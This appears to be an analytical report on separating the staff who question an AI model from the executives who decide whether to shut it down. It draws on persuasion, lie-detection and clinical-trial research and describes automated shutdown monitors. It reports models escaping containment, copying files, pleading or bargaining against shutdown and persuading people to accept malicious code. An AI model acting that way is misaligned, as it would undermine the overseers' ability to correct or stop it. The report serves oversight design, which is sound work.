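# Separating the people who talk with an AI system from those who decide its fate

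## The arrangement, the people in it and the decisions at stake

When a test goes wrong or an AI system does something nobody authorised, its developers sometimes have to decide whether to leave it in service, limit it, retrain it or switch it off. Under the arrangement described here, one group of people talks with the system and reports on it, and another group makes the decision without ever talking with it. The second group could otherwise ask the system what happened, since current systems produce fluent language. Police forces similarly separate the officer who negotiates with a hostage-taker from the commander, and courts restrict ex parte contact, which is communication with a judge about a pending case in the absence of the other parties.

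One example runs through what follows. A company tests a new model in a closed environment. The model exploits a gap in the network settings, reaches the internet and copies files from another firm's server before engineers stop it. The company now has ten days to decide whether to shut the model down for good. Three executives have the authority to make that decision. They are the *deciders*, the people who can stop, pause, restrict, retrain or retire an AI system. Two employees question the model about the incident. They are the *contact staff*, who talk with the system and report on it but have no vote on its fate.

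The *review* is the process that ends in the decision. During the review, the deciders work from a *file* of written material: logs of what the model did, transcripts of the interviews, test results, the contact staff's reports, and arguments for and against shutdown. The *barrier* is the set of rules and technical limits that keep the model's communications from reaching the deciders outside agreed routes. Here it would include a rule that the three executives open no session with the model, and probably a block on their accounts in case one of them forgets. The deciders may still learn anything about the model that the file can hold. Because the file contains transcripts, some of the model's own words will reach them by a route agreed in advance.

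### The argument for separation

The case for going to this trouble has four steps:

1. The system's future depends on a decision by a few identifiable people.
2. Words can change that decision.
3. A system that produces text for a human reader needs no further technical access in order to persuade.
4. So a company that wants the decision to rest on the evidence should cut the route from the system to the people deciding.

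The second step has some experimental support. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), a user study with 120 participants, a language model with a hidden goal steered people's decisions 65.4% of the time, although the participants were ordinary users rather than executives reviewing a file.

The third step matters most. Even if a company takes away the model's internet connection, passwords and tools, someone will still read its answers. In the example, the engineers may have isolated the model perfectly by the second day of the review, so that it can affect only the opinion of whoever talks with it. If that person is an executive with a vote, the model can still influence the decision about its fate.

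The argument doesn't require the model to want to survive. A model trained to give answers that users like may apologize and offer reassurance after an incident, and an executive may become more lenient in response. The argument also doesn't assume that the model's account is false. The main reason to hesitate before setting up a barrier is that it would block true explanations as well as misleading ones.

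The conclusion does not quite follow, though, because the model can still influence the deciders through the contact staff. If whatever swayed the contact staff also comes through in their reports, the separation makes the model's influence indirect but doesn't prevent it. The argument needs a further premise about which kinds of influence persist when the contact staff report to the deciders.

### A proposal for dedicated staff

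The most direct proposal for AI developers would create a post of "model-whisperer". At first, only model-whisperers would talk with a newly trained model. They would write no code for the company's infrastructure, change no access permissions and have no access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Other employees could talk with the model only after the company had checked it for dangerous persuasiveness, and only if nobody had modified it since. The company would never transfer model-whisperers to another post, especially one that handles weights or sets the company's long-term direction.

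The proposal addresses a slightly different danger from the one in the example. A model could talk its operators into letting it copy itself out of the company's servers, so the proposal separates the people who talk with the model from the people who run the machines. A review of a model's fate needs to separate the people who talk with the model from the people who decide what happens to it. Only the proposal's ban on transfers comes close to this, since it holds that someone who has spent a year in conversation with a model should not go on to help set the company's course. But the same protection serves both purposes, because it keeps the model from talking with anyone who could grant what it might ask for, whether that is an engineer who could give it an open connection or an executive who could keep it in service for another year.

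The proposal rests on three assumptions, and each bears differently on a shutdown review. The first is that neither other people nor automated systems can easily detect persuasion as it happens, and the author gives this a probability of only 45%. If it is wrong, the company could use less burdensome protections, such as letting the executives question the model themselves while a monitor watches for manipulation. A company with a reliable monitor would have much less reason to separate anybody.

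The author also assumes that persuasion is gradual, and that no model can win a reader over with a few words. A model that could do so would win over the contact staff in their first session, and a transcript in the file could then win over the executives. Dividing roles among humans wouldn't help much against it.

The last assumption supplies the premise that the argument for separation lacked. A model may persuade Alice without giving her the power to persuade Bob in the same way. The assumption has an exception for information that Alice would feel extremely compelled to share, which is awkward for a review because contact staff are there to share information. An employee's two-page write-up probably removes most of the effect of weeks of familiarity and an engaging manner, but none of the effect of a skilful selection of true facts. The proposal itself counts selective reporting among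 the ways a model might persuade, and a conscientious employee could pass on such a selection without ever feeling persuaded of anything. Separation should therefore do more against rapport than against a slanted account of the incident. To counter a slanted account, the company needs logs and test results in the file that did not come from the conversation.

These remain assumptions. The author concedes that such protections are hard to test while nobody has a superhuman persuader.

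### Who takes the decision now

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads a four-person panel that, according to Fortune (2025), has the authority to halt a release it finds unsafe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, keeps the same bodies and places a safety review before each stage of a model's life. If the company in the example followed this pattern, its leadership would be the deciders, and a barrier that covered only them would leave out the advisers and the board committee, who also have influence.

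The framework was built around three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Persuasion of the company's own staff appears only in a mention of "social engineering" under a category that OpenAI researches but does not formally track. An earlier version did track persuasion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes its top threshold, a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interest. OpenAI said it dropped the category because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Thezvi found this reason unconvincing. It is also irrelevant to a shutdown review, because a model far below that threshold could still sway three tired executives on one question.

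OpenAI made several such decisions in 2026. In July, its agents escaped containment during a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately halted some of its research workloads. In August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned training run on hold. On 20 September, a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release.

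The August account does not name the people who ordered the pause. Sam Altman, the chief executive, defended it in public, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety work. His defence is consistent with the leadership having ordered the pause, but does not prove that it did.

Anthropic's arrangement is less definite. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, early versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, and to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2, that officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model had stayed below a danger threshold. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026. One executive's explanation, reported in Semafor's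 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, was that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks fit, according to its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The log also records that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of Anthropic's board, can now request outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. It does not specify who would order a pause. In August, Anthropic concluded that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, so that decision already relied heavily on a written document.

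Google DeepMind's chief executive has publicly suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators, as Semafor noted, but there is no procedure to report. Anyone setting up or judging a review there would first need to establish which body decides.

Some of the people who decide a model's fate work outside the company that built it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the authority to make a company limit the use of a general-purpose model within the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and an American bill would create the same power in the United States (The Next Web, 2026). This power may not cover a model that is not on the market. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model behind the July attack as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. The decision about a model like that probably stays with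 the people who built it.

This report can give no example of a developer that keeps the people who decide a model's fate from talking with it. That is weak evidence that none does, because a company could adopt such a rule internally and never publish it. Ordinary working habits do suggest that developers don't keep them apart. IT之家 reported that once OpenAI deploys a model internally, employees can give it access to code, internal infrastructure and the workplace messaging service Slack. To separate deciders from the model, a company that works this way would first have to close channels that staff use every day.

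The nearest thing to contact staff is a group of four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with them to examine its internal models and publish what they find. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may also see training data and monitoring systems and talk with the engineers responsible. They fit one half of the arrangement, because they report on the models but do not decide what happens to them. OpenAI did not announce the other half, a rule that the people who make those decisions must not talk with the models.

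### Stopping a model without a human decision

A ten-day review begins only after the model has been stopped, and the job of stopping it is passing from people to machines. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, an automated monitor that finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. These responders cannot be shielded from the model's output, since they may have to read its reasoning and actions to judge the alarm. The default to pause gives them some protection, because a plausible explanation in the transcript is not enough to keep the model running if doubt remains.

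OpenAI wants to go further, to "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", a goal quoted in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. In September it told two members of Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). By November it had a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) adds that a monitoring system can make that decision and send the order itself. The monitor is another AI model, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

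An automatic stop leaves no human for the model to persuade, so in the first minutes of an incident it protects better than any division of roles. It works only if the monitor detects the incident. Anthropic has put more effort into testing its monitors than into automatic shutdown. Axios reported that 20 of 40 simulated attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only 8 were caught every time. OpenAI's monitor did better in the one real case available. It flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

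Whether to restart the model is a separate, slower decision. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after cutting the models off from the internet. Three days earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such documentation is a file in the sense used here, and people can decide from a file over several days without talking with the model. For the three executives in the example, the barrier would add no time to the review, but it would prevent them from asking the model questions.

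## What contact with an AI system does to a decider's judgement

How much it helps to keep the three executives away from the model depends on how much a conversation would have changed their judgement, and on how much of the same influence would reach them anyway through the file. Researchers have measured both, though mostly by studying the political opinions of members of the public.

### How far a conversation moves people

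The newest measurements come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral subject. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's position, compared with the control group.

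| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters an advantage by letting them choose the issues, paying them for about eight hours of research and offering prizes of up to £1,000. Those who returned for coaching spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI system would have written in their place. Even so, no human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

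The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote and how fast. They replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the systems did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor judges of those claims, since the share that was false had almost no correlation with their sense that the persuader had lied. An executive who questions a model directly would probably also hear claims faster than anyone could check them against the logs.

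A changed opinion need not change what someone does. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and neither AI nor human advice changed their behaviour. The AI system in that experiment had instructions to discuss the decision and stay on topic, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues told theirs to raise donations. The contrast suggests that much of the effect depends on the system trying to persuade. Nobody will have told the model in the example to argue for its own survival, so these averages may overstate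 its influence, unless its training happened to give it that aim.

Reviewers also have to judge how bad the model's conduct was, and there is a little evidence on how talking with a chatbot affects moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 young adults rated how immoral certain conduct was, then talked with a chatbot instructed to push high ratings down and low ratings up. The reported changes persisted at a follow-up with 47 of them. But high ratings tend to fall and low ratings tend to rise on a second attempt anyway. The evidence for an effect therefore depends mostly on the comparison with a neutral chatbot, and 53 people is a small sample for that comparison.

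Persuasion fades over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of their participants again, a median of ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a ten-day review would finish long before then.

### How much persuasion survives in writing

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) provides the best available estimate of the effect of reading alone, which is relevant to executives who see the model's words only in transcripts. It is an earlier and larger study by some of the same researchers, in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by one of the models instead of having a conversation.

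Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further than its written message did, which made it 41% more persuasive. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. The written message alone therefore had about 71% of the conversation's effect for GPT-4o (1/1.41) and 66% for GPT-4.5 (1/1.52). If those figures carried over to a review, executives who only read the system's messages would still be exposed to roughly two thirds of the persuasive effect of talking with it.

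The experiment's results may not carry over to deciders who read a file. The message in the experiment was written only to persuade its reader, while a transcript records answers to someone else's questions and sits in the file next to logs that may contradict it. For that reason, a file should persuade less. But the message was only 200 words long, and a file can run to hundreds of pages. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and probably contained far more material than the message, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of dialogue from the effect of receiving more arguments.

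Other results from the same study suggest that the amount of argument matters a good deal. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for simply telling it to be persuasive. "Deep canvassing", which relies on listening and on people's own experiences, did worse than the simple instruction. Giving the models personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

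Separation protects less against a slanted selection of facts than against rapport, and in these experiments most of the persuasion came from facts. Rapport may matter more after weeks of contact than after nine minutes with a stranger. For a single interview, though, separation would block rapport but not slanted facts, which are the stronger influence.

Letting an executive talk with the model but accept only short, slow answers may be an easier way to get about the same protection as keeping the two apart. In the 2026 experiments, limiting the AI systems to human speed and length cut their effect from about 13.8 points to 9.7, or 70% of its original size. A similar share of the effect remains when people read a message instead of having a conversation, though the two studies used different models, so the match may be a coincidence.

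The written route lets somebody check the model's claims before the executives read them, an advantage that neither study tested. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, they found that nearly 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Contact staff could mark such claims as false in a file, whereas a listener in a live conversation would hear them unchecked. A company that skips this check loses much of the reason for having a file.

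### Machines that object to being switched off

In two older experiments, each participant could switch a robot off. That is closer to deciding whether to shut a model down than forming an opinion about British policy is.

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play a puzzle game for eight minutes with a cat-faced robot. The robot gave either good or poor suggestions, and behaved either agreeably or disagreeably. The participants knew that switching it off would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter told them to switch it off, the robot began to beg. All 38 people in the analysis still switched it off, but they took 34.5 seconds on average with the intelligent and agreeable version and 11.8 with the unintelligent and disagreeable one. Each condition had only 8 to 11 people, and the researchers advise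 great care with the results.

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, got a different result. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes doing tasks with a small humanoid robot, then heard over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. The robot then pleaded with half of them to leave it on and said it was scared. Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who didn't hear it.

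The most likely reason for the difference is the wording. Bartneck instructed participants to switch the robot off, whereas Horstmann let them choose. Some of those who left it on said they did so because they had a choice, while others said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. The experiments also used different robots and settings, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, Horstmann's experiment is the better guide to a review, because deciders always have a choice.

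Horstmann and colleagues also varied how the robot behaved before the plea. With some people it joked and talked about itself, and with others it kept strictly to the task. The friendly manner had no significant effect on who left the robot on, but people who liked the robot more reported more stress after the decision. People who had worked with the businesslike robot and then heard it plead hesitated longest, at 14.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.2 seconds for those who heard the friendly robot plead. Horstmann and colleagues suspect that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had already formed of the businesslike robot. So a week of dull, technical work with a model may not protect an executive from being affected by its plea. Neither experiment tested the effect of reading a plea in a transcript two days later, which a barrier would still allow.

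Later work has not filled that gap. In *It was Tragic* (2025), participants sorted screws beside a robotic arm and then switched it off at a researcher's request, supposedly to prevent overheating. The arm either made a movement designed for the shutdown or did not, and the researchers recorded people's impressions in questionnaires and interviews. Work on language models has focused on the plea itself. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes detailed criteria for grading whether a model resists shutdown, for example by bargaining, asking for a backup copy or recruiting the user to argue on its behalf. These grades don't measure whether a reader gave in to the plea.

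All these encounters were short, and the worry about contact staff and executives is partly that attachment grows over months of use. A survey finding that heavy users of a chatbot feel closer to it would not prove that use causes attachment, since people who grow attached to a chatbot have a reason to use it more. To establish the cause, researchers would have to randomly assign people to longer or shorter periods of contact and then ask them to make a decision against the system. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions their work leaves open.

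### What medical trials measured

In a clinical trial, a *blinded* assessor doesn't know which treatment a patient received when judging whether the patient got better. In 2012, Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials. For yes-or-no outcomes that call for judgement, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports their result as a ratio of odds ratios of 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. An odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome with and without the treatment, so a lower number makes the treatment look better. If blinded assessors' judgements gave an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors' judgements would on average have given about 0.51.

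*Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* reports that unblinded assessors over-rated the patients who had received the treatment. The error also depended on what they were judging. Knowing the treatment is unlikely to bias the recording of deaths, as *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* points out, and the difference disappeared when reviewers pooled objective and subjective outcomes. In the example, whether the model copied the files is like a death, because it can be checked in the logs. Whether the model would do it again is a matter of judgement, which bias could affect.

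*The impact of blinding on trial results* rates this evidence as low in certainty where it compares one set of trials with another, and as moderate where blinded and unblinded assessors worked in the same trial.

Blinding and a barrier remove different things, so 0.64 does not measure the effect of a barrier. A blinded assessor may spend an hour with the patient and is only kept from knowing who received which treatment. The executives in the example have no contact with the model but know everything else, including what it earns and what a shutdown would cost. Blinding them would mean hiding whether the model belonged to their own company or to a competitor.

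A closer counterpart in medicine is the adjudication committee, a group of specialists who judge outcomes from documents. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* reports that hospital doctors in these trials usually assess the patient first, then send the committee some or all of their material. This is nearly the arrangement between contact staff and deciders, but the results are much less encouraging for separation. A Cochrane review of 47 trials, cited in *Effect of utilizing either a self-reported questionnaire or administrative data alone*, found that committees and on-site assessors produced the same estimates of how well treatments worked. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* reached a similar conclusion in a trial with 4,881 stroke patients. In cancer trials where everyone knew the treatment, *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found a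 slight difference between local doctors and central reviewers on how long patients went without the disease progressing, and none on how many responded to the drug.

Part of the explanation is that on-site doctors were often blinded already, so the committee had little bias to remove. The stroke trial's conclusion applies only where treatments are well masked. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, note that blinded assessors typically make mistakes at the same rate in both groups of patients, which does not favour either treatment. This gives a company some hope, because its contact staff know which model they are talking with and may have come to like it, so its deciders could have more bias to correct than a medical committee does.

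A committee sees only what the hospital sends, which may limit how often it disagrees with the local rater. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* describes a trial in which central raters watched or listened to recorded interviews with stroke patients and disagreed with the local rating of disability in 25.8% of cases. In MR CLEAN, an earlier trial, a single investigator interviewed the patient or a carer and wrote a report for the committee, and disagreement was only 10.6%. The later paper suggests that a written report may leave less room for differences in interpretation. The trials differed in other ways too (one covered nine countries and the other only one), but it would make sense that a committee reading one person's summary mostly agrees with that person. Executives who receive a two-page write-up may likewise repeat the contact staff's opinion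 with more authority. Full transcripts would let them disagree, but would also expose them to more of the model's own words.

Committees also make an error that doctors at the bedside avoid. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* warns that they can fail to confirm real events because paperwork is missing. In the PARAGON-HF trial, the result was borderline when calculated from the heart-failure events the committee confirmed, and nominally positive when calculated from those the doctors reported. Executives who decide from a file could similarly reject a true explanation of an incident because no log recorded it.

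### The experiment nobody has run

Almost none of this evidence involves a system arguing for its own survival to people trained to decide its fate. The participants in the persuasion experiments were paid volunteers with nothing at stake beyond a small bonus. The people who faced the pleading robots were mostly students, and the robots followed a script. The patients in the medical trials were not trying to persuade anyone.

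Training and knowledge might help the executives, but there is little sign that either would make them immune to persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 points among those who knew less.

Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, write that researchers have acknowledged this threat but "not yet systematically studied" it, and they outline the persuasion tests they think are needed. They also mention a case in which the people targeted were not laboratory volunteers. During an evaluation, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to convince people involved in an open-source software project to accept malicious code. Those people could grant or refuse something the model needed, as can an executive with a vote on a shutdown.

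## What is lost when deciders read instead of question

Keeping the three executives away from the model means they can no longer ask it what happened, which is a loss even if the separation removes all undue influence. Someone who meets a witness can observe their demeanour (face, voice and bearing), hear their words, and choose the next question. A transcript gives a reader only the words. Most of the evidence on how much demeanour and questioning help comes from experiments in which people try to tell lies from truths.

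### What a speaker's demeanour reveals

Courts believe that watching a witness is valuable. According to Wellborn (1991), in *Demeanor*, this belief underlies the requirement of live testimony and the practice of appeal courts deferring to a trial judge's findings. He concludes from the experiments then available that the belief is wrong and watching a witness may even make people less accurate.

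Later evidence mostly supports him. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical experiment, about 40 people judged 16 statements of roughly a minute each. On average, participants across the experiments were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Police officers, judges and others whose work exposes them to lies did no better than other people who judged the same statements.

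To see what demeanour adds, Bond and DePaulo examined 50 studies that presented statements in more than one form. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who read a transcript, those who heard a recording and those who watched a video with sound. People who watched the video without sound did worse than those who read the transcript, by *d* = 0.28. Here *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Bond and DePaulo treat 0.2 as small and 0.4 as medium.

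The likely reason is that a speaker's appearance carries very little information about honesty. *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) compares several reviews that pool the evidence on the signs people look for. In a large review from 2003, liars and truth tellers barely differed in eye contact (*d* = 0.01) and did not differ at all in smiling. The difference in voice pitch fell from 2.26 in a 1981 review to 0.21 in the 2003 one. Liars gave fewer details (0.30), one of the largest differences among the well-studied signs, and a transcript preserves those details.

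Many of these lies were trivial, and lies might be easier to detect when the liar has more at stake. Evanoff, Porter and Black (2014), in *Video killed the radio star?*, tested this with 20 people who had appeared on television to plead for the return of a missing relative, ten of whom had killed the relative. The 231 students who judged the pleas were right 54.1% of the time when they read transcripts and 51.2% when they watched video with sound, which is not a significant difference. The clips lasted only 17 seconds on average, so the experiment can't rule out that a long interview would reveal more.

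Wellborn describes a much older experiment, from 1924, that came closer to a trial. Two juries heard twelve witnesses in person and two others read the testimony. Four juries are too few to prove much, but the two that read the testimony reached more accurate and more complete findings, largely because both juries that heard the witnesses believed a dishonest one who told an absurd story with great self-confidence.

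### Trust that comes from taking part

In 11 studies that compared people who talked with a speaker to onlookers, Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in how accurately the two groups judged whether the speaker was lying. Five of those studies also recorded how honest the speaker seemed, and in these the people in the conversation judged the speaker more truthful than the onlookers did (*d* = 0.26). If such judgements follow a bell curve, the average conversation partner was more trusting than about 60% of onlookers.

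This adds to a general *truth bias*, the tendency to believe what people say whether or not it is true. *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine's summary of his own research, describes a related "probing effect". People are more likely to believe the same answer when an interviewer has merely questioned the speaker, but they are no more accurate in judging whether it is true. An executive who spends an hour asking the model routine questions could therefore become more confident in its honesty without being better able to judge it.

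Reading does not reliably make people more sceptical, however. Across five comparisons, Bond and DePaulo found that people judged transcripts less truthful than video with sound. But in Evanoff and colleagues' study, transcript readers believed about 12 of the 20 pleas, while the other groups believed about 10. The barrier removes the extra trust that comes from taking part, but executives who read the file may still believe too much of it.

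How much harm truth bias does depends on how many of the statements are lies. In 343 of the 384 groups of judges that Bond and DePaulo analysed, exactly half the statements were lies, which is probably unlike most real settings. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses their data with this problem in mind. The "veracity effect" is the finding that people recognise truths more often than lies. It follows that overall accuracy depends on the mix:

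accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

Suppose 90 of 100 statements are true. A reader who correctly judges 61% of true statements and 47% of lies, the average rates, would be right about 60% of the time, but would call about 40 statements lies and be right about only 5 of them. If 90 of the 100 statements were false, accuracy would fall to about 48%, and only about one in nine of the statements the reader believed would be true. This calculation assumes that people don't become more suspicious as lies become more common. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Serota, Park and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments that varied the share of honest statements. Accuracy rose steadily with that share, both for people who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched.

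In a review, an executive's sense that the model is honest has little value without an independent estimate of how often its statements are true. Contact staff can produce that estimate by checking a sample of the model's claims against the logs, but the executive can't get it from a conversation with the model.

### Questions that separate true answers from false ones

The case for letting deciders ask questions does not depend on demeanour. Bond and DePaulo point out that the people in their experiments had to judge each statement on the spot and could not gather more information. Those experiments therefore provide little evidence about how useful a good follow-up question is.

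In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), experts questioned people who might have cheated. One expert was right in all 33 of his interviews. Five other experts then conducted 89 interviews and were right about cheating 97.8% of the time. Results this far above 54% deserve some suspicion. Chance is a poor explanation for six experts all doing well, though Bond and DePaulo had warned in 2006 that the occasional high score in this field was probably due to chance.

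The students who later watched the tapes also did well. The 136 who watched the first expert's interviews were right 79.1% of the time, and the 34 who watched a sample of the other experts' interviews were right 93.6% of the time. They had no control over the questions, so most of the benefit must have come from hearing good questions and the answers. The experts beat the students by about 21 points in the first experiment and 4 in the second, but these gaps don't measure the value of asking the questions oneself, because the experts also knew more about detecting lies.

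The students watched tapes, whereas the executives would read transcripts, but transcripts did about as well as video in the earlier experiments. How much the executives lose because of a barrier therefore depends heavily on who does the interviewing. They should get much of the same benefit if the contact staff question the model skilfully, but they lose far more if the questioning is poor, because they won't see the answers that better questions would have produced.

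A useful question is one that honest and dishonest speakers would answer differently. "Did you intend to leave the test environment?" is a poor question for the model in the example, because it would probably answer no whether or not it was honest. "List every address you contacted after the network opened, in order" is better, because the contact staff can compare the answer with the network log. In Levine, Blair and Clare's *Diagnostic Utility*, small changes in the questions raised accuracy above 70% in some experiments and pushed it below chance in others, so asking a badly chosen question can be worse than asking none.

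Interviewers also have to decide when to reveal what they know. In the *strategic use of evidence*, the interviewer holds back a fact, asks for an open account, and then checks whether the account fits the fact. For example, the contact staff might know from the logs that the model listed the other firm's files before copying them. If they first ask for a full description of what the model did on the server, it is informative if the model leaves out the listing, whereas mentioning the listing at the start lets the model produce an account that fits it. *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (Anderson, 2015) reports the broader finding that police interviews go better when officers interpret the answers in light of the facts.

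Interviewers can also ask *unanticipated questions*, which a liar could not prepare for. Bond and DePaulo found that people detected unprepared lies slightly better than prepared ones (*d* = 0.14), which gives this approach some support. *Assessing lying about opinions* (2026) describes a variant in which the interviewer asks for a person's opinion and then for the case against it. A liar gives a false view first, then states real beliefs while pretending not to hold them, so both answers are lies. A truth teller is honest both times, because arguing the other side on request involves no pretence. This probably works less well on a language model, which can write a fluent case for either side whatever its training has disposed it to do.

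None of this shows that the executives would ask good questions. *Active Deception Detection* concludes that merely interacting or asking questions works about as well as watching passively, although some deliberate methods do better. An executive with an hour to spare and no training in interviewing probably wouldn't use those methods. But the executives know what they have to decide. They might see that the decision depends on whether the model would have stopped if an engineer had told it to, while the contact staff spent their session on the network fault.

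### Interviews that make predictions worse

The executives also have to predict whether the model would do the same thing again, which is different from deciding whether it is telling the truth. An interview can make a prediction worse by distracting people from better evidence. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) asked 76 students to predict other students' semester grades. They received each student's earlier grades and were told that these were the best statistical guide. For one student, they also held a 20-minute interview with questions of their own choosing. Most also predicted the grades of a student they had not interviewed.

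Without an interview, the predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.61, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After an interview, the correlation dropped to 0.31. Copying the earlier grades would have given a correlation of 0.65. Dana and colleagues attribute the loss to dilution, in which irrelevant details reduce the weight people give to relevant ones.

In the second half of some interviews, the student being interviewed secretly answered yes or no according to the first letters of the last two words in each question. The interviewers did not notice. On a four-point scale, they rated the usefulness of what they had learned at 3.31, higher than the 3.00 from interviewers who got honest answers to the same kind of question, though the difference was not significant.

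In a second study, people who only watched an interview made sense of random answers almost as readily, so a barrier may not prevent this error if the file contains long transcripts. Having an interview also made almost no difference to accuracy in that study, which weakens the case against interviews. The loss of accuracy was significant only in the first study and in the two combined.

Predicting grades is easier than predicting what a model will do, and the students had one excellent piece of evidence. The nearest equivalent in a review is a count of how often the model breaks out when it is tested many times in similar situations. A long conversation with the model could distract the executives from such results, though this is less of a risk if the company has none. Either way, questions fixed in advance are safer than a free-ranging talk, and contact staff can keep to them without the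 executives present.

### Appeals decided on paper and after a hearing

British tribunals decide some appeals from the papers alone and others after an oral hearing. Among appeals over Disability Living Allowance, a benefit for disabled people, 46% succeeded after a hearing and 18% succeeded when decided from the papers alone. People with stronger cases may be more likely to ask for a hearing, so these figures don't show that hearings cause appeals to succeed.

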